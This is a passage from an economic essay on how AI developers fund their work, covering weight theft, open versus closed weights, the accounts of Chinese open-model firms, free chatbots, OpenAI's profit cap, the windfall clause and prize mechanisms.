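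Alpha always loses more than Beta gains, because some of the profit goes to customers as lower prices. In the last row, Alpha loses $2.25 trillion and Beta gains $750 billion. Alpha would therefore pay a thief more to withhold the weights than Beta would pay to get them. But the thief could take Alpha's money, keep a copy and sell it to Beta anyway.

The estimate of the monopoly's value depends on an argument from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. If training a system could return 30 times its cost, someone would have raised less money and trained a slightly weaker one months earlier, so returns of about three times are more likely. This is reasonable if investors see AGI coming. If AGI surprised them, the monopoly could be worth far more than three times the cost of training, and Alpha could survive a theft quite easily.

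The assumption that competition only halves the profit matters even more. If Alpha and Beta sold identical systems and had plenty of computing, they might undercut each other until neither made any profit. The copy would then be worthless to Beta, so a rational Beta wouldn't pay for it. The prospect of such competition gives Alpha some protection against commercial thieves, but none against a government that wants to use the system or a vandal who wants to publish it. Alpha would also lose much less if it didn't already have a monopoly. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were about level, and a fourth company with a stolen copy of Claude would take less profit from Anthropic than Beta takes from Alpha.

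### Publishing the weights on purpose

A developer that publishes its weights gives every competitor what Beta had to buy. It also loses control over safeguards. If Anthropic finds that people are using Claude to plan attacks, it can close their accounts, change the model or withdraw it. A developer can do none of these things once people have downloaded its model, and a modest amount of further training is usually enough to remove the model's refusals. A licence can forbid removing them, but criminals generally ignore licences. Nobody has found a reliable way to let strangers run and modify a model on their own computers while keeping its safeguards in place. For now, a developer that wants enforceable safeguards has to keep the weights to itself, which means keeping its exclusivity too.

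In July 2026 supporters of open weights made their case in a public letter. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) describes the signatories as model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations. They argued that open weights make models easier to adapt, strengthen competition, and help customers avoid dependence on one supplier and keep control of the knowledge they build up. For example, a hospital that has spent two years fitting a model to its records can go on using a downloaded copy whatever happens to the developer.

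Anthropic sells access to Claude but does not offer the weights for download. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told a Senate committee in 2023 that open release was good for science when models were small, but that he thought releasing ever larger ones was a dangerous path. In its 2026 risk reports, the company also treats the weights as something to protect. The first, in February, assessed catastrophic risks from its models and included an appendix on how Anthropic protects the weights. In August the company, worried about theft, acknowledged that its defences against governments fell short.

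The export order of June 2026 supports both sides. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight, whereas anyone with a downloaded model could have kept using it. But Anthropic was able to strengthen the safeguards before the model came back, which it couldn't have done with an open model. Both sides also have a financial interest. Cloud firms can sell hosting for free models, and Anthropic would lose business to anyone who offered Claude more cheaply.

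The danger of releasing a model depends on what people can already download. Publishing a model adds little risk if existing open ones are just as good, but publishing the world's best hacking system could add a great deal. Open models are six to seven months behind in hacking, so keeping the best system closed mainly delays public access to its abilities. The delay helps if software companies use it to find and fix the flaws that the system could exploit. It helps less against biological weapons, because nobody can make people immune to them in six months.

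Mowshowitz doesn't think any compromise is possible for the most capable models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, he responded to the letter under a heading that called them "Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This." Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Among developers, Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark, its new model in 2026. OpenAI has added open models while keeping its best ones closed.

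A developer can also be partly open, publishing tools and technical information but not the weights. Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show why it might withhold some of that information too. In the model, published information makes it cheaper for a business to build a product on the developer's system, but also cheaper to switch to a rival's later. A developer that expects to lose the customer anyway publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. One that hopes to keep the customer publishes less, or lowers its fee so that the customer gains experience with its system and has more reason to stay. A law requiring full openness could therefore lead the developer to give up on keeping customers and raise its fee.

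Developers could also publish their weights late, as id Software did with Doom's source code. If a model's extra earnings halve every four months, its developer has collected seven-eighths of them after a year. Users would go that year without the weights, and the old model might still take some customers from the developer's newer ones. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, a year's delay reduces the danger only if people have built better defences by then.

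## What developers of free AI models and free chatbots earn

A developer that publishes its weights, whether immediately or a year later, has to earn money from something other than selling copies. Makers of free software could do this partly because their users ran the programs on their own computers. A large AI model needs expensive chips, so most users pay a company to run it for them. The developer can sell that service, but so can any hosting company that downloads the weights.

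Suppose a developer spends $300 million on research in six months and sells 500 trillion tokens, which cost $0.20 per million in computing. It has to charge $0.80 per million to recover the cost of its research. A host with the same computing costs and no research costs can charge $0.25 and make a profit. The developer can offer the service on the day of release, and a busy service costs less per token because the chips handle many customers' requests together. But those advantages would have to be large to make up for a price three times as high.

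A developer that offers a free chatbot keeps its model closed, so nobody else can sell it, but the developer has to pay for every free answer.

### Z.ai and MiniMax

Two Chinese developers of open-weight models, Z.ai and MiniMax, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have to publish their accounts.

| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan ($142 million) | $117 million |
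| Growth over a year | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 2.13 billion yuan ($317 million) | $297 million |
| Loss | 2.07 billion yuan ($308 million) | $358 million |

The figures come from Z.ai's and MiniMax's announcements, both titled *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). MiniMax's loss falls to $293 million if you exclude share-based pay, listing costs and a paper loss on financial instruments.

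Z.ai's research cost 8.5 times its gross profit of 252 million yuan. At the same gross margin, it would need 8.5 times its revenue, or about 8.1 billion yuan in six months, to cover research alone. To cover sales and administration as well, it would need 9.6 times its revenue. MiniMax would need about 14 times its revenue to cover research. At current sales, a higher margin couldn't cover either company's research, because both spent more than twice their revenue on it.

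Growth might raise Z.ai's gross profit above its research spending. Its revenue rose fivefold in a year, while its research spending rose by a third. If both kept growing at those rates and its gross margin stayed the same, gross profit would exceed research spending by the first half of 2028. But few companies grow that fast for three years in a row, and Z.ai might have to increase its research spending faster to keep up with American developers.

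Z.ai's gross margin was 50% a year earlier, when it earned most of its money by installing models on customers' machines. It now gets 86.5% of its revenue from metered access to models on its own service, where the margin is 24.6%. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's margin at 44% in the second quarter. Z.ai's margin is probably lower partly because it competes with other hosts, though Anthropic is also far larger.

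Z.ai also reported that between January and late August its average price for metered access roughly doubled, while the cost of producing a token fell by 80%. These figures are hard to reconcile with a 24.6% margin. If computing cost 81 cents per dollar of sales at the start of the year, as the 2025 margin implies, the two changes would have cut that to about 8 cents. Perhaps most of the improvement came after June, or the cost figure covers only some of Z.ai's models. The second-half results should help explain the discrepancy.

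For now, investors are paying for the research. In July Z.ai sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) (李, 2026, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*). That would pay for more than six years of research at the rate Z.ai spent in the first half of the year. MiniMax raised about $2 billion the same month (卜, 2026, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*). About 40% of this came from bonds that MiniMax must repay in 2027 unless the holders exchange them for shares.

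Z.ai's early shareholders have made large gains even though the company has not made a profit. On 1 September its shares traded at HK$1,230, more than ten times the January offer price, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). Investors who bought in July, at HK$1,588, had by then lost almost a quarter of their money. A founder can become rich by giving models away if investors expect profits later, but if the company never earns those profits, whoever still holds the shares will lose money.

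Z.ai argues that openness helps it commercially because wide distribution shows it how its models perform on real tasks. It had 5.8 million registered business users and software developers at the end of June, and metered access brought in about $21 per user over the half-year. MySQL, which offered a free database, made about $3 per user in a year. But MySQL's users cost it almost nothing, while Z.ai spent about three-quarters of the $21 on serving its own users.

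### Usage and spending

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured how much customers spend on open models. They collected daily figures from the OpenRouter marketplace between May and September 2025, including the tokens each model processed and the prices its hosting companies charged. They matched each model to its scores on tests of science, coding and conversation.

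Open models processed 20.67% of the tokens but brought in 4.18% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, customers spent an estimated $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek may have received much less, because the $76,000 covers every company that hosted its models.

Competition among hosts explains much of the low price of open models, which averaged $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services offered Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same, which suggests that Anthropic set the price. OpenRouter added 5.5% to what customers paid for credits, so it could earn more from a free model than the model's developer did.

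The researchers found it puzzling that customers didn't use open models more. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Among models with similar prices and test scores, open ones had 63% to 88% less use than closed ones. These figures don't prove that openness itself put customers off, because a company might choose GPT-4.1 for its reliability, its compatibility with the company's existing software, or out of distrust of Chinese suppliers.

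To estimate the cost of this preference, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that had a cheaper open rival with a higher test score and calculated the saving if every customer switched. Spending would fall by about 70%, or $24.8 billion in a worldwide market of $35.1 billion in 2025. The estimate assumes that customers care only about what the tests measure, so the real benefit of switching is probably much smaller. Users would keep the $24.8 billion. Developers of closed models would lose revenue, and developers of open models would have to share the remaining spending with the companies that host their models.

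Since then, open models have gained a much larger share of usage and spending. The table includes figures from Vercel, an American company that runs a similar marketplace for businesses.

| Marketplace and period | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
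| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter, late 2026 | 78% | Just over 25% |

The June and July figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and OpenRouter's latest shares come from ifanr's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026). Vercel counts only four Chinese developers as open and values every request at the developer's list price, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with OpenRouter's.

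The latest OpenRouter shares imply that a token from an open model costs about a tenth as much as one from a closed model, down from about a sixth in 2025. Open models still increased their share of spending because usage grew so fast. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Most of the growth came from AI agents, which send a model the same files and instructions many times during one task.

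The average price of paid tokens on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and November, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million, while total spending rose 8.4-fold. *OpenRouter年度报告* (凤凰网, 2026) attributes about a third of the fall to the reuse of stored input, which costs less to process, and 28% to customers moving to cheaper open models. Much of the fall therefore came from changes in what people buy, so individual models did not necessarily become 84% cheaper.

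Some open models have begun to earn substantial revenue. More than 90% of the July increase in open models' share of spending on Vercel came from Z.ai and Moonshot. Customers paid over eleven times as much per token for their newest models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, as for DeepSeek's. Cheap open models had gained users for months without gaining much revenue, so ability seems to matter more for revenue than openness. Z.ai's chairman, Liu Debing, told investors that he expects the price of any given ability to keep falling, but thinks developers can charge more for models that do new kinds of work, according to Yicai Global.

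Distrust of unfamiliar developers may also matter less than it did. In August Z.ai put a model on OpenRouter under the name Ox-Alpha without revealing who had made it. Z.ai reported that it became the marketplace's most used model within a week. (Trial models of this kind are usually free, which must have helped.)

### Raising prices and charging hosts

DeepSeek's weights were already public when it raised its prices in August, so other companies hosting its models didn't have to raise theirs. A developer in this position can charge more only if the other hosts are short of chips, customers prefer the original service, or the old price was so low that nobody could undercut it.

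The cost of running DeepSeek's models used to be low compared with its prices. DeepSeek published figures for one day in February 2025, when renting the chips that ran its models would have cost $87,072. It would have taken in $562,027 if every user had paid the full price of its best model. Actual revenue was much lower, because its app and website were free and it gave discounts at night. The cost figure also leaves out research and staff.

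The price rise doesn't seem to have hurt DeepSeek's popularity. In early December its V4.1 Flash led OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, about six times as many as Z.ai's most used model. However, V4.1 Flash is newer than the models DeepSeek had in August, and other companies may have served some of those tokens.

Developers could also charge the hosts. The bank Goldman Sachs has suggested that Moonshot and Z.ai might require cloud firms to buy a licence, which it calls "paid weights." According to *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026), these developers earn almost nothing when other companies host their models. Neither company had announced such a plan.

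In the first half of 2026, Z.ai's research cost 1.88 billion yuan more than its gross profit. If hosts had paid Z.ai 20% of their revenue from its models, that revenue would have had to reach 9.4 billion yuan to cover the shortfall, almost ten times Z.ai's own revenue. A licence fee could help, but it would cover the shortfall only if hosting became a much larger business.

Similar arrangements already exist. Court papers made public in 2025 show that Meta received part of the revenue of some companies that hosted its Llama models. In 2024 Mistral published the weights of its Large 2 model for research but required companies to buy a licence for commercial use, much as MySQL AB did with its database. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required no payment, but any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name.

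As with Redis, a new licence wouldn't cover versions that people had already downloaded. But AI models go out of date much faster than databases, and outsiders can't build the next one cheaply. A fee might therefore work better for models than it did for databases, if no competitor offers an equally good model without one. Several Chinese developers are currently at a similar level, so that condition isn't met.

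Developers of free models could also sell reliability. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of software developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach customers. The most common complaint, from 27%, was the cost of infrastructure, followed by security and maintenance. Red Hat made its money by solving problems like these. An AI developer could do the same, but cloud firms already sell much of the solution.

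### Companies that earn their money elsewhere

Some developers don't need their models to earn anything directly. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed model, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that Meta makes no money directly from either. Meta has no cloud business to sell them through, and many potential customers for the closed model will find the free one good enough.

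Meta earns its money from advertising, which brought in $160.6 billion in 2024. A model that made its advertisements 1% more effective might be worth $1.6 billion a year. But Meta could get the same gain from a closed model, so this doesn't explain why it publishes weights. Publishing them brings Meta free improvements from outsiders and makes it harder for rivals to charge high prices. Patience argues that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price." A customer can threaten to switch to a free model when negotiating with Anthropic, even if it never does.

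Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and sells hosting and other computing services. In August 2026 the website Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published models built from Qwen. Other cloud firms can host Qwen, but a customer that comes to Alibaba for the model may also rent storage and databases there. Alibaba's cloud business took in about 40 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2025. A 5% increase would add about 4 billion yuan every six months, more than four times Z.ai's total revenue.

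NVIDIA gives away its Nemotron models, and people need chips to run them. If free models raised its sales by 1% from the $130.5 billion of its 2025 financial year, its gross profit would rise by almost $1 billion, about as much as Z.ai spends on research in a year and a half. NVIDIA would also gain from other developers' free models if people ran them on its chips. It can't count on this, because Z.ai now runs one of its own most popular models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips.

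DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early research. A fund can use a model privately to trade, but publishing the model's weights doesn't obviously help it trade. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that openness attracts talented researchers and that the company's real protection is its team.

These businesses could fund much more research than Z.ai can. But AGI might damage them. If AI agents did people's shopping, fewer people would look at Meta's advertisements, and an AGI that could design good chips would help NVIDIA's competitors. A company like Meta can also put pressure on rivals' prices without publishing its best system, and so far Meta has published a weaker one.

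### How open a developer should be

The mathematical model by Xu and colleagues can be used to calculate when openness is profitable, and its main real-world example is Alibaba. In the first of its two periods, one developer supplies the only AI model. The developer chooses a high fee $w_H$ or a low fee $w_L$, and a level of openness $\eta$ between zero and some maximum. A business then chooses how much effort $Q$ to put into adapting the AI model for its product.

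People use the product in proportion to $Q$, and each unit of use earns the business $\theta$, out of which it pays the developer's fee $w$. The effort costs $cQ^2/(1+\eta)$, where $c$ is a constant, so openness makes adaptation cheaper. The business earns most when

$$Q=\frac{(1+\eta)(\theta-w)}{2c}.$$

In the second period, a rival offers a similar AI model at the low fee. If the business stays with the first developer, its experience divides the cost of adaptation by $1+kQ$, where $k$ measures how much experience with one developer's models helps with that developer's next one. If the business switches, it loses this benefit, but whatever the first developer published also helps with the rival's model and divides the cost by $1+\eta$. The other terms are the same for both suppliers, so the business stays if

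$$kQ\ge\eta.$$

The developer has three strategies worth considering, and the best one depends on $k$.

| Strategy | When it pays best | First fee | Openness | What the business does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | $k$ at or below a first threshold | High | Full | Switches to the rival |
| Defend | $k$ between the two thresholds | High | The most that still keeps the business | Stays |
| Dominate | $k$ above the second threshold | Low | The most that still keeps the business, which is more than under Defend | Stays |

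One of the paper's illustrations sets $\theta$ to 5, $c$ to 1, the fees to 2.5 and 0.5, and the maximum openness to 1.5. Harvest earns the developer 7.8 regardless of $k$. Over both periods, Defend earns $11.875/(2-2.5k)$ and Dominate earns $7.875/(2-4.5k)$. Defend overtakes Harvest when $k$ reaches about 0.19, and Dominate overtakes Defend at about 0.24.

| Value of $k$ | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
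|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.21 | 7.8 | **8.1** | 7.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | **9.0** | 1.29 |

As experience becomes more valuable, the developer first becomes much less open and then more open again, especially once it lowers its fee.

If a law required full openness when $k$ is 0.25, the developer would return to the high fee, which would cut the business's effort in the first period from 5.1 to 3.1. The business's effort in the second period would rise from 12.9 to 14.1, because the rival's model would be easier to adapt. The law would do more harm than good if the lost effort was worth more than the added effort. If the government subsidizes the business's purchase of a model, the business can also end up paying more, because a developer that would have charged the low fee may switch to the high one, and the increase can exceed the subsidy.

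In the model, only the developer can sell access to its AI model, which leaves out the main difficulty for Z.ai and MiniMax. If other hosts had the weights, they could undercut the high fee, and Harvest would earn little. The strategy makes more sense for a developer that publishes tools and technical details but keeps the weights private, or whose licence stops others from selling the same service. The model also leaves out research costs and assumes that the two AI models are equally capable.

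Nobody has measured $k$ directly. On Vercel's marketplace, three in five of the larger teams changed at least a quarter of their mix of models between June and July 2026. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned after the export ban, Vercel found that its usage returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Having used a model evidently didn't keep these customers on it, which points towards Harvest. But Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code. A hospital that had adapted a model to its records would probably have a much higher $k$.

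### Free chatbots

Most people who use AI for free use a closed model through a chatbot. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom use ChatGPT. In February the company reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and 50 million subscribers, or about 5.6%. If that share has held, about 67 million of the 1.2 billion now pay, leaving about 1.13 billion free users.

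The standard American subscription costs $20 a month, though cheaper and more expensive ones exist. At that price, 67 million subscribers would bring in $16 billion a year, about a third of OpenAI's annualised revenue of around $50 billion.

Subscribers also have to cover the cost of free users. According to press reports, about 70% of OpenAI's revenue was left in October 2025 after paying for the computing that its paying users needed. Let $f$ be the share of users who pay, $p$ the yearly subscription and $m$ the part of it left after computing. Subscriptions then cover the free users if the yearly cost of serving each one is no more than

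$$\frac{f\,m\,p}{1-f}.$$

With $f$ at 5.6%, $m$ at 70% and $p$ at $240, this comes to about $10. OpenAI found in 2025 that the average user sent about 26 messages a week, or about 1,350 a year. Subscriptions can therefore pay for the free service if an answer costs less than about three-quarters of a cent.

OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of an answer, but OpenRouter's figures give a rough idea. A person's request on OpenRouter averages about 3,500 tokens, according to 凤凰网. That would cost about 0.3 cents at January's average price of $0.88 per million tokens, and about 0.05 cents at November's price of $0.14. At 0.3 cents an answer, serving all of OpenAI's free users would cost about $4.6 billion a year, or $1.15 billion a quarter. OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion. Unless its free answers cost far more than this, free chat accounts for only a small part of the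 loss.

An AI agent costs much more to give away than a chatbot. The average agent request on OpenRouter contained about 86,200 tokens in October, which would cost 1.2 cents even at November's low price, and one task can take dozens of requests. A developer could afford to answer a billion people's questions for free, but could not afford to give them all agents that do their jobs. Free services will probably continue to offer weaker models or strictly limit use.

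Advertising could raise the limit on what free chatbots earn. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American users in February 2026, and by late March they were reportedly bringing in money at a rate of more than $100 million a year. That was about 11 cents a year per ChatGPT user, though most users saw no advertisements. Meta, which has sold advertising for two decades, took in about $48 in 2024 for each person who used its apps daily.

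If OpenAI earned a quarter as much from each free user, advertising would bring in about $13.6 billion a year. That would easily pay for free chat at the prices above. It would also cover almost a third of the company's losses at the third-quarter rate. People often tell a chatbot exactly what they want to buy, which should make advertisements valuable. But they also ask for advice on health and money, and some may stop trusting the answers if companies can pay to appear beside them. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence what ChatGPT recommends. Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses, has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements.

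Free users can be useful in other ways. OpenAI trains its models on their conversations unless they opt out, and someone who likes ChatGPT at home may persuade an employer to buy it. These benefits are hard to measure, but they give a closed developer a reason to serve people who will never subscribe. A developer that publishes its weights benefits much less, because it doesn't see what people do with downloaded copies.

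Neither subscriptions nor advertising would cover much of the cost of giving everyone an AGI that works all day. If an AI bookkeeper cost $2,000 a year to run, that would be more than 40 times what Meta earns from each daily user. If computing costs for the same work fell by half every year, advertising at Meta's level could pay for it after about five and a half years. By then, the developer would probably have a better system that it charged for.

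## Contracts and institutions that pay the developer and limit its share

If advertising and subscriptions can't pay for an AGI that works all day for everyone, the money has to come from somewhere else. A developer could promise in advance to keep only part of its profits. A government or charity could buy the system for everyone, or the public could own or tax the developer.

Any of these arrangements has to cover the developer's spending and compensate it for the risk of failure. It also matters whether the arrangement protects the system from theft and seizure, whether it gives developers more or less reason to race, and who could enforce it against a company that had AGI.

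### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. Four years later it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a company that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit (OpenAI, 2019). If a $10 million investment would otherwise have returned $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

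A cap of 100 times the investment still leaves a generous reward for risk. To earn 10% a year for ten years, an investor needs to get back about 2.6 times the investment on average. If the company either fails completely or reaches the cap, a 2.6% chance of reaching it is enough. With a cap of 20 times, the chance has to be 13%.

The non-profit's board was responsible for enforcing the cap, and only members without a financial stake could vote on payouts. But the board could also agree to change the terms. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, press reports in 2023 said the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of $100 billion would grow to about $620 billion in ten years.

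In May 2025 OpenAI decided to drop the cap. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not when there are many AGI companies. He also thought that serving everyone might eventually take trillions of dollars. Fortune (2025) reports that he also argued that more capital would make it easier to buy other companies.

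SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. This suggests that investors wanted the profit cap removed, though they would have had little reason to if competition had made extreme profits unlikely, because the cap would then have cost them very little. SoftBank may have cared more about other parts of the deal, or later investors' caps may have been low enough to matter even in a competitive market.

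Everyone with a stake in OpenAI now holds ordinary shares. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, had 26% of the company and Microsoft had about 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Ordinary shares give the Foundation more money than the caps would have if the company does fairly well, and much less if it does extremely well. The table assumes that the caps for all investors and staff would have totalled $1 trillion.

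| Total value of the company | Non-profit's part with the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation would also get extra shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap in the last row. At the end of 2025, its shares and its right to the extra shares were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of that value. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to reducing the risks of AI, but the Foundation would probably have to sell shares to pay for it.

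Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the OpenAI Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and keep control of the company, because a special share lets it choose the board. The non-profit kept control partly because of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and spent nearly a year discussing the restructuring with OpenAI. Their legal power over OpenAI didn't depend on its goodwill, but the restructuring still removed the profit cap.

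### The windfall clause

A developer could also bind itself by contract to give money away if it becomes extraordinarily profitable. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests a schedule based on the company's pre-tax profit as a share of world output. The company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. With world output at $110 trillion, the 1%, 20% and 50% rates start at profits of $110 billion, $1.1 trillion and $11 trillion.

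| Yearly profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $180 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.4% |
| $1.1 trillion | $9.9 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.2 trillion | $230 billion | 10% |
| $11 trillion | $1.99 trillion | 18% |

On a profit of $2.2 trillion, the company pays $9.9 billion (1% of $990 billion) plus $220 billion (20% of the last $1.1 trillion). The second row shows roughly the profit that Anthropic's share price implies it will eventually make, and at that level the company would pay almost nothing under the clause. The clause would leave any developer enough profit to recover its costs easily, but it would limit only a company far more profitable than any in history.

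Signing early is cheap. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, imagine a company with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060, when the world economy is much larger. It would then owe $488 billion a year. After discounting for the long wait and the 99% chance of never paying, they put the cost at $649 million in 2019. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year of waiting. Dividing by 1.1, the usual method, gives about $1.1 billion.)

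They argue that American law lets directors make a promise like this because courts judge its cost as of the day it was made. In 2005, when Facebook was small, it gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options from which he eventually gained more than $5.3 billion.

The promise gets more expensive as AGI gets closer. Suppose a company in 2026 has a 10% chance of owing $230 billion a year, starting in ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, signing costs its shareholders about $98 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its share sale. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive.

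A company that had signed might try to avoid the clause by moving its profits to a subsidiary or selling its AI to a company that hadn't signed. The contract can count subsidiaries' profits, and a sale wouldn't help because the sale price would also be profit. If the clause took two-thirds of the proceeds either way, the owners of an AI worth $3 trillion would keep $1 trillion if they held on to it and $667 billion if they sold it for $2 trillion.

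If a company simply refused to pay, the organisation due to receive the money could sue, but O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause probably can't deal with deliberate breach by itself. The small payments in the 1% bracket might help a little, since a company that had paid for years couldn't easily claim it never meant the promise seriously.

Governments could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better, but a company can sign a contract without waiting for a legislature, and the money can go to people in countries that cannot tax those profits.

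The clause might also make a race less dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which companies often gain by joining, and join more often when the race is more dangerous. They rarely want to leave after learning how capable their rivals are. Giving away part of the prize makes winning worth less, so companies have less reason to skip safety tests. But at a profit of $180 billion, a developer would give up only 0.4% and would still have nearly as much reason to hurry.

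### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's charter doesn't cap its profits. The company is a public benefit corporation, and its prospectus gives its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI." Directors may give up profit for that purpose, but they don't have to give away any particular amount. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the purpose, so losing her job to Claude would not give a bookkeeper the right to sue on that ground. In a listed company, shareholders need about $2 million of shares or 2% of the total, whichever is less, to bring such a suit.

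The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and has more practical power because it can also remove those directors. The founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes, so they can choose the other directors. This arrangement protects the company's purpose from investors, but nobody outside the company can force it to share its profit. The windfall clause, by contrast, sets an exact sum but gives nobody a seat on the board.

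Trustees who depend on the managers for information might also hesitate to overrule them. The trustees' power to remove directors is a real threat, but OpenAI's non-profit board used a similar power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

### Prizes and promised sales

A sponsor who offers a prize doesn't pay for failed attempts, but the developer still has to find investors to fund the work. Someone also has to judge whether an attempt has earned the prize. In 1714 the British government offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison had a clock that did this by the early 1760s, but he argued with the judges for years and received his last payment in 1773, when he was 80.

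The judges of a prize for AGI would find it harder to define than longitude, and tests of AI go out of date quickly. A developer that expected to earn $500 billion by keeping AGI to itself would also turn down a $100 billion prize for publishing it.

In an advance market commitment, sponsors promise to add to the price paid for a product, but only if people use it. Five governments and the Gates Foundation launched the best-known example in 2009, with $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. They aimed to supply poor countries with 200 million doses a year.

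A company that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years, which was 15% of the target, could receive 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Sponsors paid it an extra $3.50 a dose until that money ran out, after about 64 million doses. It had to sell the rest of the 300 million doses at no more than $3.50 each.

In 2020 Michael Kremer, an economist who helped design the scheme, and two colleagues reported that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, objected that most of the money went to GSK and Pfizer, which already had vaccines for rich countries. The scheme did more to increase factory construction than to encourage the invention of a new vaccine.

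Something similar could work for particular uses of AI. Suppose it costs $5 a year to run an AI tutor for one child. Sponsors could pay the developer an extra $5 for each of the first 100 million children, or $500 million in total, if it agreed to charge only running costs after that. The developer could keep its weights secret. But $500 million is less than 1% of the $60 billion that AGI might cost, so the scheme would help spread a system whose development had already been paid for by others.

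### Kremer's patent buyout

In 1998, Kremer proposed that the government buy patents and let everyone use the inventions. It would use an auction to determine how much to pay.

1. Companies submit sealed bids for exclusive ownership of the patent. A winning bidder would pay the second-highest bid instead of its own, so it has no reason to bid less than it thinks the patent is worth.
2. The government multiplies the second-highest bid by a fixed markup, because an invention is usually worth more to the public than to its owner.
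3. It offers the inventor this sum, and the inventor can refuse.
4. If the inventor accepts, the government usually makes the invention free for everyone. But in a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder gets the patent and pays the second-highest bid.

Without that random sale, bidders would know that they could never win, and they would have no reason to bid carefully.

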